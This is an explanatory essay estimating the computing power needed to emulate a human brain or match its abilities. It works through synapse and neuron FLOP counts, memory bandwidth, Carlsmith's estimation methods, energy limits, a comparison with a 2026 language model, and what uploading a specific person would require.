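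The totals appear as bars on a chart, but they are easy to reconstruct. The inputs are 86 billion neurons, 170 trillion synapses and a time step of 0.1 milliseconds. An integrate-and-fire neuron needs between 4 and 40 FLOP per millisecond, so all the neurons in the brain need between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If each neuron is instead modeled as five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments, each needing about 1,000 FLOP per millisecond, the total rises to about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

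The synapses cost much more. A Tsodyks–Markram synapse has about three changing quantities, and updating them takes roughly eight FLOP per step:

1.7 × 10^14 synapses × 8 FLOP × 10^4 steps per second ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

Synapses therefore account for about 97% of the total. Switching from point neurons to five-compartment ones multiplies the computation needed for the neurons by a hundred or more, but this barely affects the total as long as the program updates every synapse at every step. Even at one FLOP per synapse per step, the total would be 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The synapse count matters more, and 170 trillion may be low, since it is close to the count for the neocortex alone. With 10^15 synapses, the more complex model would need 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

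Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a human emulation of this kind would need a very large cluster, but not one beyond xAI's Colossus. They put the theoretical peak of the original Colossus, which had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at more than 10^20 FLOP/s. That comparison is too generous because the peak relies on special circuits for multiplying large, dense grids of numbers, an operation that is constant in AI training but rare in brain simulation. On its general-purpose circuits, an H100 performs about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, so 100,000 of them would reach 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about half of what the model needs.

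Moving the data is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. If the computer stores 16 bytes for each synapse, four to identify the neuron it connects to and twelve for its three changing quantities, the synapses take up 2.7 petabytes in total. The supercomputer El Capitan could hold them in its 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so storing them would take 34,000 chips. But reading every synapse 10,000 times a second means moving 2.7 × 10^19 bytes per second. An H100 can read about 3 × 10^12 bytes per second from its memory, so this would take about nine million chips, compared with about 200,000 for the arithmetic. Programmers could reduce the traffic by reusing some data without fetching it again, but they would have to cut it more than fortyfold before arithmetic became the limit.

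Published tests support this. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Cremonesi and colleagues, who found that memory bandwidth and delays in the links between chips were major bottlenecks for every type of neuron simulation they studied, from point neurons to models with many compartments.

### Updating synapses only when spikes arrive

Updating every synapse at every time step is mostly unnecessary, because most synapses are idle at any given moment. If neurons fire once a second on average, a program with 0.1-millisecond steps updates each synapse 10,000 times for every spike that reaches it. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating how its state has changed since the last one. This works for a Tsodyks–Markram synapse because its variables follow simple exponential curves between spikes, so a formula gives their values after any interval.

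Each update is more complicated, taking perhaps 100 FLOP compared with eight in the step-by-step version. But at one spike per second, the synapses would need only 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is 1/800 of what the step-by-step version would need.

The total falls by much less, because the Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe continuous changes and still need an update at every step. The neurons' 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s then make up nearly all of the total, which is about a thirtieth of what it was. Zanichelli and colleagues write that event-driven synapses would cut the computation their more complex model needs by "several orders of magnitude" in every organism they considered, but for the human brain these figures support a reduction of only about one and a half orders of magnitude. The saving also shrinks when many neurons fire at high rates, because the program must track a huge number of simultaneous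 events.

Lower numerical precision can speed up an emulation without reducing the number of operations. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 32-bit ones, and each number takes half the space. But a 16-bit number holds only about three significant digits. If learning strengthens a synapse through a long series of tiny changes, each one may be too small to register.

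Neither method reduces the number of synapses the computer must store. With event-driven updating, about 7,000 H100s could handle the arithmetic, so memory determines the size of the machine. Adding long-term plasticity might double the storage to 32 bytes per synapse. Using 16-bit numbers for everything except the identity of the connected neuron would reduce this to 18 bytes, or 3.1 petabytes for the whole brain, which would fill the memory of about 38,000 H100s. Fitting the emulation on 10,000 H100s would require discarding roughly the weakest three-quarters of the synapses.

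An estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s therefore depends on some optimistic assumptions. The lower end assumes that most synapses can be removed. Nobody has tested this in a detailed brain model, and it could erase memories if weak synapses help to store them. Even the upper end assumes that 16 bits are enough for learning. Storing the plasticity data in 32 bits would raise the number to about 55,000. Newer chips would lower it, since 3.1 petabytes would fit on about 11,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips.

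To run in real time, the emulation also needs all its chips to finish each step and exchange their spikes within 0.1 milliseconds. Specialised machines called neuromorphic computers use event-driven processing and keep memory close to the circuits that use it. One of the largest, Intel's Hala Point, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It has about one neuron for every 75 in the human brain, but only one synapse for every 1,300.

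### A simulation with 86 billion neurons

Lu and colleagues' 2024 model, which ran on about 14,000 graphics chips, had as many neurons as the human brain. It ran at roughly 1/120 of real time, so simulating an hour of brain activity would take about five days. Using 120 times as many chips would not necessarily make it run in real time, because adding chips also adds communication between them.

The model was much simpler than a brain. It used simplified neurons without the branching dendrites and detailed ion channels of a biophysical model, and its connections were not based on a complete map of a human brain's synapses, because no such map exists. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers had fully proofread only around 100 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in H01, a well-known sample of human temporal lobe. The run is good evidence that a computer can store and update a network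 of this size, but not that simplified neurons are enough for an emulation, since nobody had a brain's actual wiring to put into it. The Allen Institute describes today's largest models as "simplified mammalian scale brains".

### How complex one neuron is

When synapses are event-driven, the neuron model accounts for most of the computation, so its level of detail strongly affects the total. Simulating each neuron with 500 compartments instead of five would raise the computing power needed for the neurons from 4 × 10^17 to 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

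The case for modeling neurons in more detail rests largely on dendrites. A point neuron only adds up its inputs, but real dendrites can combine inputs in more complicated ways and produce their own spikes. In one set of recordings from living animals, which Carlsmith cites, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure the complexity of a single neuron in a 2020 preprint. They gave random synaptic inputs to a detailed biophysical model of one type of cortical neuron, then trained artificial neural networks to predict the model's voltage and spikes to the millisecond. The network that succeeded had seven layers of 128 channels each. When the researchers removed the currents from the model's NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. These receptors let more current through when the surrounding membrane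 is already active, so the effect of one input depends on others nearby.

Carlsmith calculated that the larger network performs about ten million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond of activity, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Simulating 10^11 neurons this way would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, excluding learning. That is more than a hundred times the 2025 estimate for the five-compartment model.

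This estimate is for one way of imitating a neuron, and an emulation could use another that needs less computing power. At 10^6 FLOP/s per compartment, the same computing power would run about 20,000 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments for every neuron, while detailed models usually have between a few dozen and a few thousand, so running the biophysical model directly would probably take less arithmetic. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might be enough. Carlsmith adds that a system can be hard to predict without being able to do much computing itself. For example, predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't be used to run a supercomputer's calculations.

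The preprint gives better evidence that a point neuron leaves something out, although the neuron it studied was itself a model. Researchers cannot yet record or control all the inputs to a real neuron's dendrites, so they can't run the same test on a living cell. The preprint proposes another test, which is to teach a real cortical neuron a task that the network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do far more than simple models allow.

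Other studies have found that fairly simple models can reproduce most of a detailed neuron model's output. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues predicted the output of one detailed model with a two-layer network, which explained 94% of the variation, compared with 82% for a single layer. In 2018, Ujfalussy and colleagues reached more than 90% accuracy on another detailed model by adding up the inputs and applying one dendritic transformation to the sum. These tests used different neurons, inputs and measures of success, so they don't directly contradict the 2020 result. No one knows whether 90% is good enough, because small errors in each neuron could cancel out or build up across a whole brain.

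The AI researcher Dario Amodei suggested a more general reason to expect dendrites to add only modestly to the computation required, which Carlsmith illustrates with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. Adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP, and deciding whether to fire takes perhaps ten more. If the model instead divides the inputs among ten dendritic branches, each of which adds up its own 100 inputs and transforms the result, the total rises only from 1,010 to 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more branching points than inputs, so on these assumptions the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

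That limit assumes the program processes every input at every step. In an event-driven program, only about one of the 1,000 inputs might be active in a given millisecond, but the branches might still need updating at every step. Adding a hundred branches could then multiply the computation by a hundred or more. The argument is therefore weakest for the event-driven programs that would reduce the computing power a human emulation needs.

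### Where the burden of proof lies

Because the evidence is so incomplete, estimates depend heavily on whether a researcher starts from simple models or from full biophysics. Simple models have had some successes. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and related animals produce the rhythms that control its muscles, and single-compartment models reproduce those rhythms well. Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron circuit from this system and found that very different synaptic strengths and cell properties could produce similar rhythms, so an emulation might not need every parameter to be exactly right. But Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that most models fail to capture how smoothly the real circuit moves between modes of operation.

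Those who start from full biophysics reply that neuroscientists tend to study the circuits that are easiest to model. Success with these circuits is weak evidence about the rest of the brain if other circuits remain unmodelled because simple models don't work for them. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm *C. elegans*, said in an interview for the 2020 study that no model yet captured even half of the worm's behaviour, although the worm has only 302 neurons and their wiring has been known for decades. He recommends planning for the most demanding estimates until the question is settled.

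The worm gives good reason not to assume that a wiring diagram and simple model neurons will be enough to emulate a brain. It is much weaker evidence that emulation takes a lot of computing power, because under either of the 2025 models, a single modern graphics chip could handle a brain that small. The main thing researchers lack is data on how the worm's neurons and synapses behave.

Evolutionary arguments can support both low and high estimates of the computing power needed. Early neurons probably did something simple, and human neurons don't look very different from those of much simpler animals, so complex brains may have evolved through new combinations of simple parts. But the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that evolution works by adding complexity, and that there may be good reasons for the complexity it has added.

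Artificial neural networks strengthen the case for using simple neuron models in task-equivalent AI. Their units do little more than add up weighted inputs and apply a basic transformation, yet the networks can perform demanding tasks. This shows that simple units can support intelligent behaviour, but not that a modeller could substitute them for the neurons in Ruth Adler's brain and still have a model that works as her brain does. Assuming by default that a model needs full biophysical detail is therefore more reasonable for emulation than for task-equivalent AI. Even for emulation, that assumption can lead to an overestimate of the computing power needed, because an emulation doesn't have to reproduce details whose effects are lost in the brain's own noise.

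Sandberg and Bostrom propose finding out by experiment how much detail an emulation needs. Researchers would build a reference model at the highest possible resolution, then remove detail step by step and see when its behaviour changes. At the most detailed levels, however, even a reference model of one neuron is out of reach. Zanichelli and colleagues note that simulations that track individual atoms usually cover picoseconds or nanoseconds, and only a few microseconds even on the best hardware, while ion channels often take milliseconds or longer to open and close. Such simulations can supply numbers for coarser models, but researchers will have to test whether those models leave out too much by comparing them with living cells and small animals.

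## How much computing power it takes to match what a brain can do

A model that only has to do what a brain does can leave out anything that doesn't affect the results. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any task a human brain can, given the right software. Because this number has to be enough for every task, the most demanding task determines it.

Carlsmith's estimate is of an amount of computing power that would be enough, which may be far above the minimum. The minimum is harder to establish because that requires ruling out every design that uses less, rather than finding one that works. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who advised the study, expected the two figures to be close for at least some tasks, because he thought the brain performs them almost as efficiently as possible and uses most of its resources to do so. Carlsmith did not investigate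 this. If Christiano is right, a good brain-based estimate is also evidence about the minimum.

The study estimates the computing power needed to match what a brain can do in four ways: modeling the brain's signals, scaling up from parts of the brain that computers can partly imitate, applying a physical limit to the brain's energy use, and comparing the brain's internal communication with a computer's.

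### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith puts the most weight on the mechanistic method, which models the brain's signals. It assumes that events inside a cell affect performance only through the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. The basic calculation is:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike

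If the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and its neurons fire an average of 0.1 to 1 times per second, then 10^13 to 10^15 spikes cross synapses every second. Many earlier estimates assumed firing rates of 10 or even 100 spikes per second. The main evidence for the lower rate is the brain's limited energy supply. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for only about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, and that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings may show higher rates because they miss neurons that seldom fire. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent.

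The simplest model uses one FLOP per spike, to add the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for this sum, because one study found at least 4.7 bits of information in the strength of a synapse, or about 26 distinguishable strengths. At the high end he allows 100 FLOP per spike. That covers the 40 that Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated for modeling how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves a margin for whatever else the simple model misses.

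The program also has to calculate when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the program may have to update each neuron hundreds or thousands of times for every spike. A unit like those in artificial neural networks, updated every 10 milliseconds, takes about 100 FLOP/s. A model by Izhikevich that reproduces many known firing patterns takes about 10,000 FLOP/s, and a single Hodgkin–Huxley compartment takes about a million. Carlsmith thinks a million is more than the tasks require.

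Learning is one of the largest uncertainties. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse based on the activity on both sides of it take perhaps three to five FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, takes roughly twice as much computation as running the same network without learning. A model by Benna and Fusi gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new learning is less likely to overwrite old memories. It might take 2 to 30 times as much computation as a model with one number per synapse. Based on this evidence, Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning too.

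| Part of the model | Low estimate (FLOP/s) | High estimate (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes crossing synapses | 10^13 spikes × 1 FLOP = 10^13 | 10^15 spikes × 100 FLOP = 10^17 |
| Firing of neurons | 10^11 neurons × 100 FLOP/s = 10^13 | 10^11 neurons × 10^6 FLOP/s = 10^17 |
| Learning | Less than 10^13 | 10^15 spikes × 100 FLOP = 10^17 |

The rows add up to roughly 2 × 10^13 – 3 × 10^17, which Carlsmith rounds to 10^13–10^17 because the inputs are rough.

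He adds no computation for the brain's other signals because most are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than spikes. For example, a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of a neuropeptide. Even if each glial or other non-neuronal cell took as much computation as a neuron, the total would only double. Electrical junctions are harder to dismiss because a program might have to update them every millisecond. They would then dominate the total unless they were about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses.

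The most important assumption is that the program can be event-driven, updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Updating every synapse once a millisecond would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. The assumption is less secure for learning than for signaling, because learning may depend on slow chemical changes that continue even when a synapse is inactive.

The method can also overestimate the computing power needed. Counting one FLOP per transistor per clock tick for a V100 chip, which has 2 × 10^10 transistors and 10^9 ticks per second, gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 200,000 times its real speed. Counting synapses could similarly overestimate what is needed to match the brain. In local networks of thousands of neurons, about ten variables may describe most of the activity, perhaps because single neurons are so unreliable that the brain uses many of them to represent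 one quantity. A digital computer does not need that redundancy. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures stronger than those for higher ones, but nobody knows how far the redundancy extends, and the chip's factor of 200,000 can't be used to estimate the brain's.

### Scaling up from the retina

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. It multiplies the computing power needed for that job by the size of the whole brain relative to that part. This avoids having to decide which biological details matter.

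Moravec chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million fibres carry its output to the brain, and he treated each one as reporting edges or movement in a small patch of the scene. His work on robot vision suggested that detecting an edge or a movement takes about 100 calculations. People stop seeing separate images at about ten per second, so he assumed ten detections per second:

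10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

Moravec estimated that the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. He rounded this to 100,000, which gives 10^14 calculations per second for the brain.

One objection is that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusts to enormous changes in brightness. It also helps suppress the blur when the eyes jump.

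The multiplier from retina to brain is also uncertain. Moravec used a retinal weight of 0.02 grams, but Sarpeshkar's figure is 0.4 grams, which would reduce the multiplier to about 4,000. Comparing neuron counts gives a multiplier of 1,000 to 10,000, and comparing synapse counts gives 100,000 to a million. This range of multipliers puts the brain's computing power between 10^12 and 10^15 calculations per second. Sandberg argued for counting neurons because the retina and the brain differ too much in structure to compare by volume. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed.

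The retina is also not typical of the brain. It probably changes less with experience, and its signals flow almost entirely in one direction, so it might take less computation to imitate than an equal amount of cortex. Moravec argued the reverse. Because sight is so important to survival, he thought, evolution has probably packed more computation into the retina than into most nerve tissue.

Estimates based on more recent retina models are much higher. Carlsmith used two artificial neural networks, from 2017 and 2019, that predict the spikes leaving the retina. He estimated that covering a whole retina with them would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. The result depends heavily on how many cells each network is assumed to cover. The 2019 network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one second of activity, and this barely changes with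 the number of cells it predicts. Dividing by 2,500 cells, as he did, gives about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, while dividing by the ten or so cells in a typical experiment gives 200 times as much. Both networks are also designed to reproduce the retina's actual spikes, which is closer to emulation than to Moravec's task of finding edges and movement.

Another version compares the visual cortex with EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition program that uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. Processing ten images a second, roughly the human rate, takes 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle estimate, Carlsmith supposes that this kind of recognition occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and that fully human-level recognition would need 100 times as much computing power. Scaling up to the whole brain then gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He says that both adjustments are guesses and that it may not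 make sense to assign the task a fraction of the visual cortex.

### A limit from the brain's energy supply

The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum on the heat a computer must release when it erases information. Adding 3 and 5 erases information, for example, if the machine keeps only the answer, because 8 could also have come from 2 and 6. The minimum for each bit is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At the brain's temperature, about 310 kelvins, this comes to:

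1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second:

20 ÷ (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

In 2016, Sandberg published a limit of 1.6 × 10^22 bit erasures per second for the brain, but he assumed that erasing a bit takes 1.3 × 10^−21 joules, less than half of what Landauer's formula gives at body temperature. With either energy figure, the brain cannot erase much more than 10^22 bits per second.

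The resulting limit on FLOP/s depends on how many bits each operation erases. An ordinary 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least eight bits. A computer with the brain's energy supply could therefore perform at most about 9 × 10^20 of these operations per second. Today's digital designs for multiplication erase about 500 bits each time, which would lower the limit to about 10^19.

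But the brain might not work like that. In theory, a machine can perform any calculation while keeping enough information to reconstruct the inputs, and so erase almost nothing. For example, finding the two prime factors of a large number can take an enormous number of FLOP, but it need not erase anything, because multiplying the factors gives the number back. Landauer's principle alone therefore cannot rule out that the brain does a great deal of computation for every bit it erases.

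The argument against such a brain comes from biology. A typical spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the Landauer minimum energy to send what is roughly a yes-or-no signal. Each molecule of ATP, the brain's main fuel, releases about 36 times the minimum, and Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules for useful computation equivalent to one FLOP. The brain uses no more than 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, which implies less than 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Michael Frank, who works on computers that erase almost no information, thought some brain processes might come close to that ideal. Carlsmith still considers it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, but his confidence comes mainly from what experts told him about the brain's energy inefficiency and from the lower figures that most other methods give.

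### Comparing communication

The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how quickly it moves information. Christiano roughly estimated that the brain sends 10^9 bytes per second over long distances and 10^11 between nearby neurons, while a V100 chip sends 3 × 10^11 to other chips and 10^12 to and from its own memory. If evolution did about as well at computation as at communication, the brain should need no more than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s. Including memory raises the estimate, because at one byte per synapse, storing the brain's connections would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, with a combined speed of 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers by how fast they can follow links through a network, and arrived at 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith checked none of these estimates in detail and gives them little weight.

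### Why 10^15, and who doubts it

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is less than 10%. These are his personal degrees of confidence, and they leave a substantial probability that the requirement lies between the two numbers, a million-fold range.

Many earlier estimates also fall between 10^12 and 10^17, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of them multiply the number of synapses by the firing rate, so a flaw in that method would affect all the estimates that use it.

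Some of the experts he consulted took much higher figures seriously. Eric Jonas suggested that computation in dendrites could raise the requirement by one to five orders of magnitude over a simple neuron model. Konrad Kording argued that the brain may learn by adjusting its ion channels as well as its synapses. Ion channels are far more numerous, so this would increase the computation needed for learning. Rosa Cao raised the more general problem that digital computers are fast and reliable because their operation doesn't depend on most of what happens physically inside them, whereas the brain may use such details.

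Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, did not try to interview a representative sample of experts, and he suspects that his way of finding them favoured people sympathetic to lower figures. Several of them said that opinions on the question, sometimes including their own, can come from gut feeling, the tradition a scientist trained in, or wanting one's own research to matter. The case for 10^15 as a central estimate is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the judgement that simple models of neurons capture most of what matters, and no one has yet built a brain model that could confirm that judgement.

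### What an emulation has to keep

Correcting the arithmetic in Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a spiking neural network gives 10^19 FLOP/s, ten thousand times Carlsmith's central figure. Part of the difference arises because they count ten FLOP per synapse a thousand times a second, while even his high estimate for transmitting spikes is 100 FLOP per synapse once a second. An emulation can save computation in the same way, by updating synapses only when spikes arrive. The event-driven version of the five-compartment model in the previous section needs about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is close to the top of Carlsmith's range. If simple neurons are enough for emulation, emulation and task-equivalent AI may need similar amounts of computing power.

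Matching what a brain can do takes less computing power than emulating the brain when a program can get the same result through simpler computations. For example, locusts have a neuron that helps them escape approaching objects, and its dendrites and cell body appear to carry out a few mathematical operations, including multiplication and taking logarithms. A program that only has to warn of a collision can do that arithmetic directly, whereas an emulation of the locust has to model the electrical activity that produces the answer.

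Matching what a brain does on a task can take far less computing power than emulating the brain. If Ruth Adler, the accountant, multiplies two nine-digit numbers in her head, she uses a great many neurons for a long time, and an emulation of her would have to simulate that activity. A computer multiplying the numbers directly can do it in one step. No one knows of such a shortcut for most of what people do, and for tasks that the brain already performs efficiently, such as recognising objects, a computer may need almost as much computing power as an emulation would.

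Two of the emulation estimates, 10^22 for electrophysiology and 10^25 for metabolism, exceed the limit of 7 × 10^21 set by the brain's energy supply. They don't contradict it, because the limit applies to how much computation the brain could be doing, and simulating a brain's physics, like simulating a hurricane's, can take far more. AI Impacts lists both estimates alongside one from Eric Drexler, and all three could be correct. Drexler compared AI programs with the parts of the brain that do similar work and put the brain's "basic functional capacity" below 10^15 FLOP/s.

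### The run-time compute of a 2026 language model

In 2020, no artificial system did enough of what people do to test these estimates. Language models now write working software from a description, one of Carlsmith's example tasks, and anyone can roughly estimate how much computing power a model uses if its developer publishes the model's size.

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its parameters are the numbers its developers set through training. For each new token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP, per parameter it uses. Many recent models contain a large number of separate blocks and use only a few of them for any one token, so the calculation should count only the parameters used for that token, called active parameters.

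Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. It has about a trillion of them, of which about 32 billion are active for each token. At 50 tokens per second, it needs:

2 FLOP × 3.2 × 10^10 parameters × 50 tokens per second = 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s

This is about a three-hundredth of 10^15 and below the bottom of the mechanistic range. The assumed speed is also generous, since people talk at only about three or four tokens per second. The calculation leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, and with 100,000 earlier tokens it could raise the total to a few times 10^13. Developers of the strongest closed models do not publish those models' sizes, but a model with thirty times as many active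 parameters would still need only about 10^14 FLOP/s for a short text.

So a system can do some demanding intellectual work with much less than 10^15 FLOP/s, let alone the 10^18 or more of many emulation estimates. That fits Carlsmith's view that the brain-based figures may be higher than necessary. But it does not show that 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, because his F has to cover every task a person can do. A model that writes good software may still fail at visual puzzles that most people find easy, and Kimi K2.5 does not control a body. Nobody knows whether closing such gaps would take a larger model or only better training. Scaling up from the model's figure to a whole brain's would raise the wheelbarrow problem, since nobody knows what fraction of a brain the model replaces.

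Long reasoning also complicates the comparison, because the speed of a single copy of a model is a poor guide to how much computation a result took. A model may generate tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and developers often run many copies on one problem and choose the best result. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its open-weight mathematics model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition by generating and checking large numbers of proofs.

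A fairer test is to add up all the computation a system uses within the time allowed. Carlsmith's Putnam example allows six hours, which at 10^15 FLOP/s comes to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Ignoring the computation used for attention, that is enough for Kimi K2.5 to generate some 340 million tokens, or for about 300 copies of it to run for the full six hours. A system that needed thousands of copies to finish in time would exceed this total, even though each copy used less than 1% of it. Copies that serve different customers should not count. If a data centre does the work of 10,000 accountants, the computing power needed to replace Ruth Adler is only the share that does her job.

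Arithmetic is also a small part of what it takes to run the model for one person. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K2.5 would fill the memory of 13 H100 chips, but its arithmetic would use well under 1% of a single chip's peak speed. Fetching the active parameters 50 times a second would use about half of one H100's memory bandwidth. Companies use the chips more efficiently by answering many users at once, so that a chip can use each parameter it fetches in several conversations.

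## What copying one particular person adds

A program that takes over Ruth Adler's accounting work doesn't have to resemble her, and neither does a generic emulation. People who hope to be uploaded usually want more. They may want software with a human-like mind, software with their own memories and character, or software that they will become, so that Adler could expect to wake up inside the computer. These are separate achievements, because an emulation could think like a human without remembering Adler's life, and even one that remembered all of it might be someone else.

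Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion for memories and character requires an emulation to resemble the original brain more than any other brain does, and to keep most of the person's memories and skills. Telling people apart takes little information, since thirty-three well-chosen yes-or-no questions would single out one of the world's eight billion people. Keeping most of Adler's memories and skills takes far more.

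Participants at the 2007 workshop disagreed about how much detail copying a particular person requires. Fiala thought the minimum was level 4, and that the full chemistry would probably need level 6 or finer. Others thought individual properties would need at least level 5, which would take about a hundred times as much computing power as level 4.

At any given level of detail, though, an emulation of Adler needs no more run-time compute than a generic one. Both programs solve the same equations for about the same number of neurons and synapses, and they differ only in their starting values. Copying a particular person raises the requirement only if individuality depends on finer detail than human-like behaviour does. Kurzweil, for example, gave a separate, higher figure for uploading.

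### What is individual and what people share

Much of what makes a brain individual is probably in its wiring. In a brain with 86 billion neurons, it takes about 36 bits to specify which neuron a synapse leads to. Recording the synapse's strength takes about five more, if it has one of 26 distinguishable values. For the whole brain, that comes to:

1.7 × 10^14 synapses × 41 bits ≈ 7 × 10^15 bits, or about 0.9 petabytes

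Neurons mostly connect to others nearby, so a more efficient code might halve this figure. The human genome, at two bits for each of its three billion base pairs, holds about 0.75 gigabytes, roughly a million times less. Genes therefore can't specify each of a brain's connections. They can only guide how the connections grow, which also depends on chance and experience.

People largely share the rules by which each type of neuron responds to its inputs and changes with use. Researchers could work out these rules once and reuse them in every emulation, adjusting for genetic differences, but they would have to map each person's wiring separately.

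It is less clear whether copying a particular person requires recording the molecular state of the synapses. Two synapses of the same size and shape may contain different receptors, and so have different effects. If shape predicts strength well enough, a map of the wiring might be sufficient. Otherwise, a scan of Adler's brain would also have to record its molecules, which would affect the scan's duration and cost.

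If a slice of tissue is lost, the builders of a generic emulation can fill the gap with something typical from another brain. They cannot replace Adler's memories that way in an emulation of her. Linssen and Koene point out that the reconstruction of a fly larva's brain appears to have missed some synapses, and that similar errors in a person's emulation could cause amnesia. Missing 1% of a human brain's synapses would lose 1.7 trillion of them. That might do little harm if the losses were random and each memory was spread over many synapses, but it might do much more if the software kept missing the same kind of synapse.

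### Frozen synapses and wrong update rules

Even a perfect scan captures the brain at a single moment. An emulation with frozen synapses keeps every long-term synaptic strength at its scanned value. It might still behave like Adler for a short time, greeting a client and recalling last year's tax return. But it couldn't form lasting memories, so it would lose track of the client soon after the conversation moved on.

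Henry Molaison lived with a partial version of this. After surgeons removed much of his hippocampus in 1953, he could form almost no new conscious memories, although his intelligence and personality seemed largely intact. Synapses in the rest of his brain could still change, and he learned new motor skills. A frozen emulation couldn't learn even motor skills, so it would probably fare worse than he did.

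Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models for personality and for learning on separate scales, with the learning scale running from seconds to years. They say their report doesn't address whether an emulation would preserve personality. Their estimates of computing power also leave out long-term plasticity, so they are not estimates of what it takes to upload someone.

Adding plasticity helps only if the update rules are right, and small errors could matter a great deal. People who have lost a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that moment-to-moment signalling is fairly robust. Mood and learning are more sensitive to small chemical changes. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form new memories, and common antidepressants can alter emotional responses. Linssen and Koene give the example of the COMT gene, whose protein breaks down dopamine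 in the front of the brain. A common variant is associated with better working memory. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might be like Adler on a drug she can never stop taking, recognisably herself but with a different temperament or a worse memory.

The errors could also build up. Suppose a faulty update rule strengthens some of Adler's synapses by an extra 0.1% each day. After a year they would be 1.001^365 ≈ 1.44 times as strong as they should be. Real neurons have ways of pulling their synapses back towards a normal range, and these might correct the fault in an emulation too. But these mechanisms are also update rules, so the modellers would have to get them right.

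### Choosing the level of detail by testing

Nobody can yet say from theory how much detail an emulation needs to preserve a person, so Linssen and Koene propose choosing the level of detail by testing. They define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match those of the real person, and would measure it both in the network and in behaviour.

Network tests compare measures such as firing rates, the gaps between spikes and how closely neurons fire in step. They can expose technical faults, such as a simulation time step that is too long, which makes neurons fire together when they shouldn't.

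Many standard psychological tests measure behaviour. The N-back test measures working memory by having a person watch a series of letters and respond whenever one matches the letter a set number of places earlier. Others test planning, language, dexterity or social understanding. Linssen and Koene would add personal tests of particular memories and of skills in the person's own field. Adler's emulation might have to recall a teacher's name and find the error in a set of accounts.

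The aim is to match the original's scores, even the poor ones. If Adler has dyslexia, her emulation should have it too.

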